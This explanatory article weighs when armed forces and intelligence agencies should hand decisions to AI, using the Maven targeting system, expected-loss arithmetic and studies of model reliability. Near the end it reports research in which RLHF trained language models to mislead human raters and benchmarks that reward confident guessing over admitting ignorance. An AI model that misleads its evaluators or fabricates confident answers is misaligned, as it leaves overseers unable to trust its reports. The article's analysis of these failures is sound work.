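# When to Delegate Military and Intelligence Decisions to AI

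## What it means to delegate a decision to an AI system

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search imagery, sort reports, rank targets and draft plans. Most of this software is for decision support, meaning that it gives people analyses, rankings, predictions or recommendations for a decision that they formally make. Delegation begins when the output settles part of that decision. An armed force can authorize this in writing or let it happen because nobody has time to check the output. How much evidence to require before delegating to a system is an open problem, and the answer depends heavily on which part of the decision the system takes over.

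### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, and early versions searched drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after staff protests, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest public account of the workflow. It draws on official demonstrations, company documents and a recent book about the project.

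Maven starts with data from drone video, satellite and radar imagery, signals intelligence and written reports. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. The platform puts all of the data on one map. This matters because people used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing them, according to an estimate by Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project.

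Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, then draw a yellow box around each possible target in the video and imagery. Analysts review these labels. When a user selects a target, another algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other units that could strike it, and the user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one and orders the strike from the same screen. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the last step for artillery, in which Maven automatically sends the target data and the fire order to the gun or rocket unit once a person approves.

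Language models, which produce and summarise text, have widened what the software can propose. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can now have the software list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. Anthropic's Claude supplied these functions until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its contractors to remove it.

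A person therefore approves at least two things, the label and the strike. Probasco, who observed the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developing the system through its exercises, lists further steps between the two in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). Soldiers narrow the finds down to lawful targets, prioritize them and assign them to firing units, and the chain of command approves the request. By the time an officer sees a request, earlier steps have already left out a good deal of information.

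Probasco also found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, this compares an exercise with a war, and it is evidence only of efficiency. CSIS goes further and concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any sacrifice of rigour or judgement, but it gives no error rates. Use of the system has spread regardless. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that an agreement of October 2026 opened it to every Marine command. Officials say that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day, and that US forces used it to find and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war on Iran. Ukraine also uses it to help intercept Russian attack drones, and Poland plans to buy it to support command, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed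 Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*.

### Four stages of a decision

Asking whether "a human makes the decision" in such a workflow is unhelpful because the decision has several parts. The standard way of dividing them comes from general research on automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and acting on that choice. The model was meant as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. An older scale had ranked whole systems on ten levels from manual to autonomous, but this model rates each function separately, so a system can be almost autonomous in one and leave another entirely to people. Maven automates much of the gathering and, after approval, much of the acting,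 while choosing formally remains with people.

Surveillance mostly involves gathering information. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from imagery for the US government, runs the computer-vision side of Maven. The NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says this system locates objects faster and directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. Using it this way gives the system authority over what analysts pay attention to, so if it overlooks a truck, probably no analyst will ever consider that truck.

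Intelligence triage, the sorting of material by how urgently someone should read it, is a form of analysis. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said in 2025 that the agency was using AI to sift the millions of detections it receives each day (MeriTalk, *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, 2025). Sorting by importance is harder to check than detection, because two analysts will usually agree on whether a detected object is a truck but may well disagree on whether it matters.

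Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco offer a detailed proposal for command planning, which falls under choosing. American air planners need 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day's flights, because they must match hundreds of targets with weapons, aircraft, crews, escorts and tankers. They propose using software like that which parcel companies use for deliveries to match aircraft to missions, while people keep the judgement in mission planning. This division is sensible but less clear than it looks, because when there are too few tankers, the algorithm that allocates them also determines which targets wait until the next day.

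Strategic advice is partly analysis and partly choice. In an example from the same paper, a system serving a combatant commander (the senior officer responsible for a whole region) would point out unusual behaviour by an adversary, assess the risk and suggest ways to reduce it or deter the adversary.

Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, argued at a 2023 panel that it matters more to keep people in the later stages of a decision than in the earlier ones (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). He said that when software only detects objects, the people who receive its output have a chance to catch its errors, but when it selects actions, they have much less chance to do so. A contributor to E-International Relations (2022) is more concerned about the earlier stages, arguing that decisions are the outputs of a process and that people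 can give up control well before the final choice. Policy debate nevertheless focuses on that choice; US policy on autonomous weapons, for example, calls for "appropriate levels" of human control over force. The contributor's example is the "decision point" in US doctrine. Planners write down in advance when a commander will have to choose, along with a course of action for each set of conditions. If software then reports that a set of conditions holds, the plan already specifies what to do.

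The two positions are compatible, because Pavlin's buffer exists only where people at later steps can check something besides the software's output. The same limit applies to errors not caused by AI. Klare reports from a preliminary assessment that American intelligence maps did not show that a school building in Minab, Iran, had long since passed to civilian use. No later step caught the error before the US struck the school in February 2026.

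### Formal and effective delegation

Formal delegation is an explicit grant of authority to a system to settle a question or take an action. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators activate that mode. Intelligence agencies do something similar with the products they issue. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) labels some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and NGA director Frank Whitworth told a conference that "no human hands" take part in disseminating them, Breaking Defense reported. Readers can see from the label that a machine generated the product, and a named official answers for the policy.

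Effective delegation occurs without formal authorization when a system's output settles a question in practice because nobody checks it, regardless of the rules. Suppose software ranks 10,000 reports by likely importance and an analyst reads the top 50. She has judged those 50 herself, but she has delegated to the software the decision that each of the other 9,950 can wait. If the one report that warns of an attack is ranked 4,000th, she will miss it however carefully she reads the first 50, and nobody will learn of the ranking error because nobody reads the rest.

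An agency cannot simply forbid the use of AI to rank material for analysts, because they cannot review it all. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and no one reviewed the footage. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Most of the material will go unseen with or without a ranking. Without one, people choose what to look at by habit or chance, so a ranking should be judged by whether it helps them miss fewer important items.

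Human approval can also become less meaningful as the pace rises. Probasco writes that Army leaders hope firing units will one day make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people attempted that and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to assess a tank in open desert, but probably not a house.

At the panel that Woodcock recorded, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska defined decision support by the need for a human to turn the output into action. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross replied, in effect, that the human may be no more than a "rubber stamp". He offered no measurements to support this warning, and some evidence points the other way. Probasco found that operators in the 18th Airborne Corps disabled algorithms when they noticed accuracy slipping. So people can keep real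 authority over a system, at least where they can see its errors.

### False alarms, misses, base rates and calibration

Judging whether a system's errors are tolerable requires knowing the base rate and the numbers of false alarms and misses. Suppose software searches satellite images of 10,000 vehicles for mobile missile launchers, and 20 of the vehicles are launchers. The base rate is the share of all cases that are what the system is looking for, here 0.2 percent. The software flags 118 vehicles, of which 18 are launchers. The other 100 are false alarms, vehicles wrongly flagged as launchers. The two launchers it fails to flag are misses. The software is a good detector by most standards, since it finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags only about 1 percent of the other vehicles, but 85 percent of its flags are wrong because launchers are so scarce.

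Both kinds of error depend on what the software is built to detect, which is rarely what a commander needs to know. Davison said on the same panel that an algorithm gives only a technical proxy for a legal judgement. If a model correctly detects a man with a rifle, it has not raised a false alarm, but attacking him may still be unlawful.

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a system attaches 90 percent confidence to 200 statements, about 180 of them should turn out true. If only 140 do, the system is overconfident, even though it is usually right. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) shows that the wording of a forecast matters too. A screen could display a 90 percent chance of an uprising, or it could report that unrest followed within a given number of weeks in 90 percent of past cases with the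 same indicators. The second version is better because it prompts readers to ask how many cases there were, and 900 out of 1,000 is stronger evidence than nine out of ten.

A forecast must also be specific enough to be proven wrong. The paper's title alludes to King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire, which fulfilled the prophecy.

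### What makes a decision strategic

Some decisions leave almost no track record to score. For the purposes of delegation, decisions are strategic when they are rare, hard to reverse, directed against an adversary, and often without a clear right answer even in hindsight. This depends little on rank, since a junior officer deciding whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft in peacetime may face a strategic decision, while a general setting a fuel schedule faces a routine one.

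When events are rare, an AI system has few examples to learn from. Probasco and colleagues contrast uprisings, of which the data contain hundreds at most, with weather, where forecasters have vastly more observations and well-understood physics but can still see only about a week ahead. An adversary makes prediction harder by hiding its most valuable capabilities and planting false signs, so the data partly reflect what it wanted others to see. Some uncertainty remains no matter how much data there is. A thousand tosses can establish that a coin is fair without helping anyone predict the next toss, and much the same is true of an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. Probasco and colleagues also cite a literature review's conclusion that researchers have adequately validated few tactical or operational models that are not based on physics.

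A commander who acts on a system's warning may never learn whether it was correct. Suppose a system warns of an attack, the commander moves ships into the area, and no attack comes. The ships may have deterred a planned attack, or the enemy may never have planned one. Nobody can classify the case as a correct warning or a false alarm, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the ships. Even a hundred such cases would not show how reliable the system is.

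A strategic decision usually includes routine tasks whose results can be checked and corrected. Counting the warships in a harbour happens every day, other sensors can confirm the count, and tomorrow's image can correct today's mistake, even if the count feeds a warning of war. Advice on what to do about the warships is not routine and cannot be checked or corrected in these ways. Evidence that a system counts warships reliably may therefore justify delegating the count to it without showing that it gives good advice.

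The threshold is the evidence required and the conditions a system must meet before it receives authority over a particular stage of a decision. For the analyst's queue, that evidence could include the measured rate of important reports among those she never opens. For advice on war, it is far less obvious what record would be enough, or whether anyone could collect it.

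## Comparing the cost of machine errors, human errors and delay

People and machines both make errors, so a case for delegation has to compare two imperfect ways of making the same decision. The usual measure is expected loss, the average cost per case of the errors and delays that each way produces. For a choice between acting and holding, such as whether to strike a suspected missile launcher, the formula is:

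Expected loss = (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + cost of delay

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that are flagged, and the miss rate is the share of real ones that are missed. The three costs can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for all of them. Delegation is worthwhile only if the machine's loss is lower than the existing human process's, and testers have to measure both on the same cases. If an agency gives the machine the clear daytime images and leaves the cloudy ones to its analysts, the analysts will look worse than they are.

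### A worked example

Suppose a headquarters has to decide which suspected launchers to strike, and one in five is a launcher. Missing a launcher does 10 units of harm, and a false alarm (a strike on some other vehicle) does 100. Delay by the staff does 0.5 units of harm per case, and the machine causes no delay.

| | Human process | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 3% |
| Miss rate | 15% | 5% |
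| False alarms per 1,000 cases | 16 | 24 |
| Misses per 1,000 cases | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 95.4% | 96.6% |
| Loss from false alarms, per case | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Loss from misses, per case | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Loss from delay, per case | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected loss per case | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Delegating to the machine would be a mistake, even though it is faster and makes 34 errors per 1,000 cases where the staff make 46. It misses 20 fewer launchers but makes eight more mistaken strikes, and each mistaken strike does as much harm as ten misses. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference in harm because it counts every error equally. Harmless vehicles are also four times as common as launchers, so one extra percentage point on the false-alarm rate does as much harm as 40 extra points on the miss rate.

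The margin is small, and changing any one assumption can reverse the result. The machine becomes the better choice if a false alarm costs less than 87.5, if a miss costs more than 15, if the staff's delay costs more than 0.6, or if launchers make up more than a quarter of the suspect vehicles. At the much lower base rates typical of watchlists, false alarms matter even more.

### Measuring the human baseline

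The staff's error rates are harder to measure than the table suggests because, as with warnings of attack, the decision often determines what anyone can learn afterwards. Courts have the same problem with bail, because no one can learn whether a defendant kept in jail would have returned for trial.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a way round this problem, used in a trial covering 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge received a recommendation from a risk score based on age and criminal history. Randomization made the two groups of defendants alike, so the researchers could calculate how much the recommendation changed the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself. They could also calculate limits on how much better or worse the score would have done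 alone.

The recommendations did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. The researchers then varied how much a false alarm (demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved) counted relative to a miss, from a hundredth as much to 100 times as much. The judge did better than the score once a false alarm counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed court appearance, or 0.35 times as much as a new violent crime. Below those ratios, the data did not show which did better. Llama 3, a language model given the same information, also demanded bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did.

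These were interim data from one county, on a simple score and a language model that is now old, so they don't show how military software would perform. The method is more useful than the finding because an intelligence agency could apply it by randomly withholding a system's recommendations from some cases and comparing the results. The agency could then rule out an option without first agreeing on exactly how harmful each outcome would be.

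### When nobody knows the costs

Some agreement on costs is still necessary. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example in which an event has a probability of 30 percent, a false alarm costs 20 and a miss costs 80. Acting has an expected cost of 14 and holding has an expected cost of 24, so acting is better. Comparing the two options requires knowing both the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss.

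Nobody can look up the cost of a mistaken strike. It includes the deaths, the effect on allies and the chance of retaliation, and some people refuse to assign costs to certain decisions at all. An armed force can instead calculate the answer for a range of costs and publish the point where the answer changes. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for software that decides whether to offer a donated kidney in the normal order or outside it. The researchers set the cost of a false alarm at 1 and tried seven costs for a miss, chosen in advance and ranging from 0.1 to 9. For each one, the best policy is to act when the probability is at least 1 ÷ (1 + cost of a miss).

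In the launcher example, a miss is a tenth as harmful as a false alarm, so the headquarters should strike only if the vehicle is at least 91 percent likely to be a launcher. If a miss were nine times as harmful as a false alarm, 10 percent would be enough.

The base rate may be uncertain too. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) therefore multiplies the odds by the cost ratio, which gives the factor of 40 in the launcher example, and checks whether the preferred option stays the same over the plausible range. If a headquarters can only place the cost of a mistaken strike between 50 and 200, its evidence does not settle the matter, because the break-even point of 87.5 lies inside that range. Its commanders can then debate whether the cost is above or below 87.5, which is probably easier than agreeing on a figure.

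### Common-mode failure and rare large losses

Two systems can have the same expected loss but very different worst months. Suppose a headquarters handles 1,000 cases a month. A group of analysts who err independently might produce about 24 false alarms every month. A single model might produce 20 in 99 months out of 100 and 420 in the remaining one, perhaps because the enemy has started using a new fuel truck and the model mistakes every one for a launcher. Both average 24 a month. The bad month is an example of a common-mode failure, in which one fault produces the same error in many decisions at once.

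The model and the analysts are equally good if harm is proportional to the number of errors, but the model is worse if harm grows faster than that. If harm grew with the square of the monthly number of errors, for instance, the average harm from the model would be nearly four times that from the analysts (2,160 against 576). Harm from mistaken strikes plausibly grows in something like this way. A government can apologize and pay compensation for one mistaken strike, but several hundred in a month would look like a deliberate campaign, and the other side might respond as if it were one. Harm from false alarms that only waste an analyst's time does not compound like this, and a common fault may even be preferable because 400 identical errors are easier to notice and fix than 400 unrelated ones.

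People also have common-mode failures. The outdated map entry for the school in Minab could have misled anybody who relied on it. But there is some evidence that AI models err together more than people do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. He measured each model's error as the gap between the probability it gave and the outcome. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference to the models' correlation.

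The measure probably exaggerates the problem. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes alone would determine their errors. The models are also at least a generation old. However, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites separate findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. An agency that buys a second model to check the first should therefore measure how often both fail on the same cases, rather than assume that models from different suppliers fail independently.

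A single headquarters cannot easily see this risk. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organization that adopts it, yet leave them worse off overall than independent, noisier judgements would. Every Marine command can now use Maven. Each might find in its own trials that the software outperforms its staff, but those trials would not measure the harm done if all the commands made the same mistake at the same time.

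### Irreversible actions and the value of waiting

The formula also treats acting and holding as equally final. A commander who holds fire can usually still strike an hour later, but a strike cannot be undone. Averages over single decisions leave out the value of keeping that choice open.

Suppose the probability that a particular vehicle is a launcher is 92 percent, just above the cut-off. Striking now has an expected loss of 8 (an 8 percent chance of a mistake with a loss of 100), and letting the vehicle go has an expected loss of 9.2. On these figures, the headquarters should strike. But suppose a drone could make another pass and establish what the vehicle is, and the risk of losing track of it in the meantime carries an expected loss of 2. Waiting would then be better than striking now or letting the vehicle go.

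*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human review of an AI system's answers. A review is worth doing when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss it would prevent. With a 30 percent chance of a fault, an agency should carry out a review that costs a fifth of the loss but not one that costs two fifths. The drone pass is well worth making, since it costs 2 percent of the loss from a mistaken strike and the chance of a mistake is 8 percent. Waiting that brings no new information has a cost but no benefit. A real pass would seldom be conclusive, and a reviewer who merely glances at the same screen may catch very little, so in practice the benefit of waiting is smaller than these examples imply.

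There is little reason to delay delegating actions that people can easily undo. If the software only turns a camera towards the vehicle, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of camera time. It could therefore be reasonable to let a model control where the camera points long before giving the same model, with the same error rates, any authority over strikes.

### The case for delegating early

Most arguments for delegating sooner are about the harm caused by delay. In its January AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, told commanders that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It ordered officials to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and to report monthly on deployment speed. In July, the navy approved a strategy that also aims to speed up decisions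 (U.S. Navy, *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data*, 2026).

The department's memorandum contains no estimate of either risk, and no single ranking of them could hold for every decision. It also does not distinguish the speed at which forces adopt software from the speed at which the software lets them decide. An air defence crew may have seconds to respond to a missile, but that doesn't justify skipping a month of testing before the crew receives the software. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate, but without the error rates from testing, nobody can tell whether the machine's loss is lower than the staff's. A 30-day cycle makes this harder to judge because each new model has its own error rates, so the old comparison no longer applies.

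Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the department for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. This is slightly unfair, because the memorandum also calls for measures of "mission impact". But the memorandum does not define those measures, and a programme whose funding depends on how many people use its software has a reason to promote use.

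The time savings can be large. In the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, passing a target from the soldiers who found it to the unit that would fire took more than 12 hours in 2020 and later less than a minute, according to Republic World's *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*. That saving matters more for a mobile launcher, which will have moved within 12 hours, than for a bridge. More importantly, most of the time was saved by moving data faster, which an armed force can do without delegating any judgement. A fair comparison therefore gives the human process the same networks and displays as the machine. If better communications cut the staff's delay cost in the worked example from 0.5 to 0.1, their loss would fall to 2.0, and the machine would need a lower loss than that to do better.

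A second argument is that soldiers judge targets under stress, when tired and with an incomplete view of events, as the management scholar Michael Santoro points out in a piece for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Critics object that combat is too novel for a model to handle, and he replies that one person under extreme time pressure has no obvious advantage in a novel situation either. He is right that the fair comparison is with a tired officer. But he gives no error rates for either side, and his reply shows at most that neither deserves much trust. A person may at least recognize that a situation is unfamiliar and hold fire, which leaves the decision to be made later. An exercise could measure whether people do this more often than software.

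The strongest argument for adopting a better tool quickly is the harm done by leaving it unused. If a mistaken strike counted as a loss of 50 instead of 100, the loss per case in the worked example would be 1.3 for the machine and 1.6 for the staff. Over a month of 1,000 cases, keeping the staff in charge would then do as much additional harm as six mistaken strikes. Anybody who proposes another month of trials should count this harm. But it arises only if the machine is better, and the trials are how an armed force finds that out. Shadow running, in which the system processes live cases but nobody uses its outputs, shows whether it is better without exposing anyone to its errors, though the force forgoes the benefits in the meantime.

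### The case for delay

The harm done by taking ten minutes over a decision depends largely on how quickly the enemy can act in that time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that US forces already use decision support to get targeting information to commanders faster in the war against Iran. A military that expects its next opponent to do the same has a reason to speed up as well, which makes delay more harmful to both sides. In the worked example, the staff's delay cost has to rise only from 0.5 to just over 0.6 before delegation becomes the better choice. Each side could then rationally adopt a machine that makes 50% more mistaken strikes than its staff did, even though the machine had not improved.

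This argument is a good reason to doubt calculations that treat the harm from delay as fixed, but a weaker reason for one country to hold back alone. If its adversary has already sped up, delay is harmful no matter who started the race. The argument is also weak when no opponent is waiting to act, as when an agency sorts a backlog of old imagery.

Another problem is that whoever supplies the numbers can choose them to get the result they want. An office that wants to field the machine can tip the calculation in its favour by putting the cost of a mistaken strike at 80 instead of 100. Nobody can prove the office wrong, because nobody can observe the true figure. Opponents of the system can do the same by choosing 200, so letting them do the calculation instead would not solve the problem. Someone with no stake in the programme could fix the range of costs before the trial begins, as the kidney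 researchers did, and the trial report could state the break-even point. The costs would still be guesses, but it would be much harder to pick one after seeing which gives the desired result.

### The trade-off as a design choice

Santoro uses the example of a white van to illustrate the choice between the two kinds of error. Intelligence has linked a white van to a threat, and soldiers see one approaching that could contain explosives or a family. Any rule for responding, whether a person or a machine applies it, will let some dangerous vans through or lead to attacks on some harmless ones. Santoro argues that people should set the balance between these errors before deploying the system, basing it on doctrine, law and political accountability, rather than decide van by van under pressure. On this view, the officials and engineers who set the balance exercise the real judgement, and operators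 should watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

The way many detectors work supports his point. They give each case a score and flag those above a cut-off. Suppose engineers raise the cut-off on the machine in the worked example, so that its false-alarm rate falls to 2 percent and its miss rate rises to 12 percent. Its accuracy drops slightly, from 96.6 to 96 percent, but its expected loss falls from 2.5 to 1.84. That is well below the staff's 2.4, so the machine is now the better choice. By raising the cut-off, the engineers have accepted 14 more missed launchers per 1,000 cases in return for eight fewer mistaken strikes, which is a military and political decision even if it looks like a software setting. If nobody makes that decision deliberately, the machine will use the supplier's default cut-off.

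Armed forces already have a model for making such decisions in advance. In mission command, the leader states the intent and sets the risk threshold, and subordinates decide for themselves within those limits. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this idea to machines. The parallel is imperfect because mission command depends on trust and on subordinates who use their initiative when local conditions call for it. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several of its principles only in some contexts.

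The Patriot air defence system shows what can happen when conditions change. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. The batteries also fired on two coalition aircraft and killed three crew members. Two of the eleven engagements were wrong, an error rate of 18 percent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

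The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The board estimated that 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a tiny false-alarm rate could result in two friendly aircraft being shot down in a month. There were other causes too. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and some batteries had weak links even to their own headquarters.

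Santoro's argument still holds in this case, but it needs an addition. The designers' choice was defensible for a war with many missiles, but the army used the system in a war with very few. The right probability at which to fire depends only on how harmful each of the two errors would be, but the probability that a track is a missile depends on the base rate. A radar track that is probably a missile during a mass attack is probably a friendly aircraft when thousands of them are flying for every missile. Someone in the field therefore needs the authority and the information to change the setting. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control over the system's major actions, which would bring back some of the delay that the automatic mode was meant to avoid.

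## Why convincing output is weak evidence of reliability

Comparing a machine's expected loss with that of a human process requires the error rates of both. People who use a language model seldom have these figures, so they tend to judge the model by reading what it writes. They can see whether an assessment is fluent, detailed, well organized and confident, but usually not whether it is correct, because they asked the model for an answer they didn't already have.

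### What a convincing answer reveals

A convincing appearance is useful evidence only if right answers look convincing more often than wrong ones do. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the share of right answers that look convincing by the share of wrong answers that do.

Odds after seeing a convincing answer = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 70 percent of the reports a headquarters receives are right. When people write the reports, those who have not done the work often produce something vague, so perhaps 80 percent of the right reports look convincing but only 30 percent of the wrong ones do. A convincing report is then 86 percent likely to be right. If a language model writes the reports, perhaps 95 percent of the right ones and 90 percent of the wrong ones look convincing. A convincing report is then only 71 percent likely to be right, barely above the 70 percent for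 all reports. Officers who learned to judge reports written by people will therefore trust the model's reports too much.

Even if a model were more accurate, someone would still have to measure its accuracy. Readers could trust the convincing answers of a model that was right 95 percent of the time, but they could not learn this from the answers, which would look much the same at 70 percent.

### How training produces fluent errors

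In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace fluent errors, or "hallucinations", to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a huge body of text. The researchers compare this with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, and prove that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model generates errors at at least about twice the rate it would missort statements.

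Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Much of what an intelligence analyst wants to know, such as who took command of a particular battalion last month, is probably more like a birthday than like spelling.

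A model's invented answer can look just like a real one. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. When GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout were asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, each gave a specific, plausible title and a year, all of them wrong. These tests date from May 2025, and the models did not search the web for the dissertation, so current systems with search would probably do better.

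The second stage, post-training, could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Of ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. Developers who compete on these scores have a reason to build models that guess.

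The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in each question and deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a target of 90 percent, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right. The cut-off for striking a suspected launcher uses the same arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues think basing the penalty on real harm is impractical for general benchmarks, because harm varies by use. But an armed force testing one system for one task could base the penalty on its own estimate of the harm.

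Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise respond "I don't know". Both claims can hold, since the proof concerns agreement with the truth on all inputs, while the database system declines to answer most of them. An agency can therefore reduce false statements by having a system decline more questions, but this can also do harm if an unanswered question was about an attack.

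### Training on human approval

Developers also train models on human ratings, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. This training can make wrong answers more convincing without correcting them, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

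*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments comparing training on an imperfect reward with training that rewarded only correct answers. Rewarding only correct answers increased correctness, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted also grew much less than under the imperfect reward. In the question-answering task, the explanations became less convincing and readers chose "unsure" more often. Uncertainty is better than confident acceptance of a wrong answer, but a product manager looking at satisfaction scores might see it as a decline.

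In programming, by contrast, training on correctness made the human evaluators both more confident and better calibrated. But the researchers could run each program against a set of tests, and nobody has an equivalent for a plan to deter an adversary.

### Reader confidence and actual accuracy

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, a probability that users do not normally see.

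With the models' ordinary explanations, participants were little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer higher about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ranking the answers by the models' internal confidence would favor the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. The models therefore had useful information about which answers to doubt, but most of it did not reach the reader.

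A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong. They scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference too small to mean much. An agency that asks its software for fuller justifications may thus trust the answers more without judging them any more accurately.

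Participants responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing responses, but it suggests that software could help readers by showing doubt where the model's own probabilities indicate it.

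The models are old, most participants lacked expertise, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models were right on only 50 to 63 percent of the selected questions. An analyst reading about a region she has studied for years would probably do better than the participants. But agencies are most tempted to rely on software for subjects their staff do not know well, and then the staff are in much the same position as the participants.

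### Why a model's reasons may not explain its answer

One safeguard might be to ask the system for its reasons. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps leading to an answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer.

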